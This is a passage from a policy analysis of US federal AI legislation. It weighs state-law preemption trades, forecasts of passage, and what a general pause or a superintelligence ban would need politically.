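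Trahan's new plan for a federal minimum would please most Democrats but give companies and the White House little reason to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 54 Democratic senators and three Republicans support a strict testing bill without preemption. The bill fails because it is three votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. If adding preemption loses eight Democrats but gains 15 more Republicans, the bill has 64 votes and can pass. Trump might also sign it.

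Preemption becomes more valuable to companies each time a state acts. California will soon certify independent evaluators, and New York's governor wants to build on the state's RAISE Act, according to Trahan. If more states require audits, each with its own forms and deadlines, developers may accept tougher federal rules to escape them, which gives Democrats a reason to wait. But a frontier developer can probably comply with most state laws by following the strictest one, so the savings from a single standard may be smaller than lobbyists claim.

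Congress could make the trade safer for the states by limiting preemption to catastrophic risks from frontier models, leaving existing state laws alone, and ending preemption after a few years unless Congress renews it. Delaying preemption until evaluators have begun work under the federal system would be the most useful protection, and would close the gap in the July bill.

This route suits outside testing and incident reporting best, because the three state laws cover the same subjects. It could also work for liability, since companies would like to stop juries in fifty states from applying different rules, but a weak federal law could leave victims worse off than no federal law. It would help little with electricity, because BAAJA already leaves retail rates to the states.

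### Forecasts of passage

Reuters wrote three days after the election that any AI legislation would face "steep odds" under Trump. In the same report, Ed Mills of the financial firm Raymond James said that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate." Mills did not give a number, but the two views are compatible. If most people put the chance of a law at one in ten, for example, he could put it at one in three and still think a law unlikely.

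In the newsletter Transformer, Shakeel Hashim makes the much bolder forecast that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in early 2027. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Marketplace that at least a couple of the chip measures have as much as a 65 percent chance of passing. He also predicted a deal in which Trump would get Huang back at Nvidia and Congress would get more control over chips. Steinhauser campaigns for stricter AI policy, so he may be too hopeful, though Scott's endorsement the same day supports his forecast.

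People disagree partly because they have different bills in mind. "Any legislation" was too broad even in November, because Trump signed BAAJA within a month. The odds are worse for a mandatory testing law, which needs several things to go right. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Democrats agree on a text, a 60 percent chance that enough Republican senators then support it, and a 50 percent chance that Trump accepts the result. The chance of a law is then 24 percent. If attaching it to a must-pass bill raised the chance of Trump's acceptance to 80 percent, the total would be about 38 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone who is optimistic about each step can still expect the bill to fail.

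Hashim's timetable looks less likely than his general view. *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Democrats' plans for their first 100 days include quick votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) notes that members had already introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, and committees will need time to choose among the bills that replace them. Democrats will also be investigating Trump's finances, and Hakeem Jeffries has not ruled out a third impeachment. Trump has made deals with opponents before, but he may not want to give Democrats a victory while this is going on. Because the defense bill usually passes in December, late 2027 is a more plausible date than spring.

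### What a pause or ban would need

A general pause or a ban on superintelligence would require Trump to give up his goal of beating China to it. He told the United Nations that America had to win that race, and the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw it. He can accept outside testing, shutdown switches or higher electricity charges and still pursue that goal.

Overriding a Trump veto would take every Democrat, 11 Republican senators and at least 28 House Republicans, and the bill had no Republican sponsors when it was unveiled. The other routes are no easier. A defense bill is poorly suited to creating a new cabinet department and 20-year prison terms, and the leaders of several committees would have to approve the addition. Offering preemption of state laws in exchange for the bill would be worthless to companies, because they want a single set of rules so that they can keep building.

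A narrower measure could avoid some of these problems. Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement would leave companies free to improve their models with human researchers, so Trump would not have to abandon the race entirely. Trahan's proposal, a power to pause a single dangerous model, is narrower still. The administration has already taken a similar step against Anthropic, although its June directive restricted who could use the company's models and did not order it to stop training new ones.

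Trump could also reach a pause through a deal with China. At the United Nations he objected to global control, but he might not see a bargain he made personally with Xi Jinping that way. A formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which means 11 Republicans if everyone votes and no Democrat defects. An override would need the same number, but those Republicans would have to defy Trump rather than follow him. He could sign a less formal agreement without the Senate, but if existing powers did not allow him to make American companies stop training models, he would still need a law.

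A disaster could change votes faster than any negotiation. Even then, Congress would probably turn first to bills that already have Republican sponsors, such as Lieu and Moran's bill to create a shutdown power. The disaster would improve a ban's chances only if it convinced Republicans that testing and shutdown switches were not enough.
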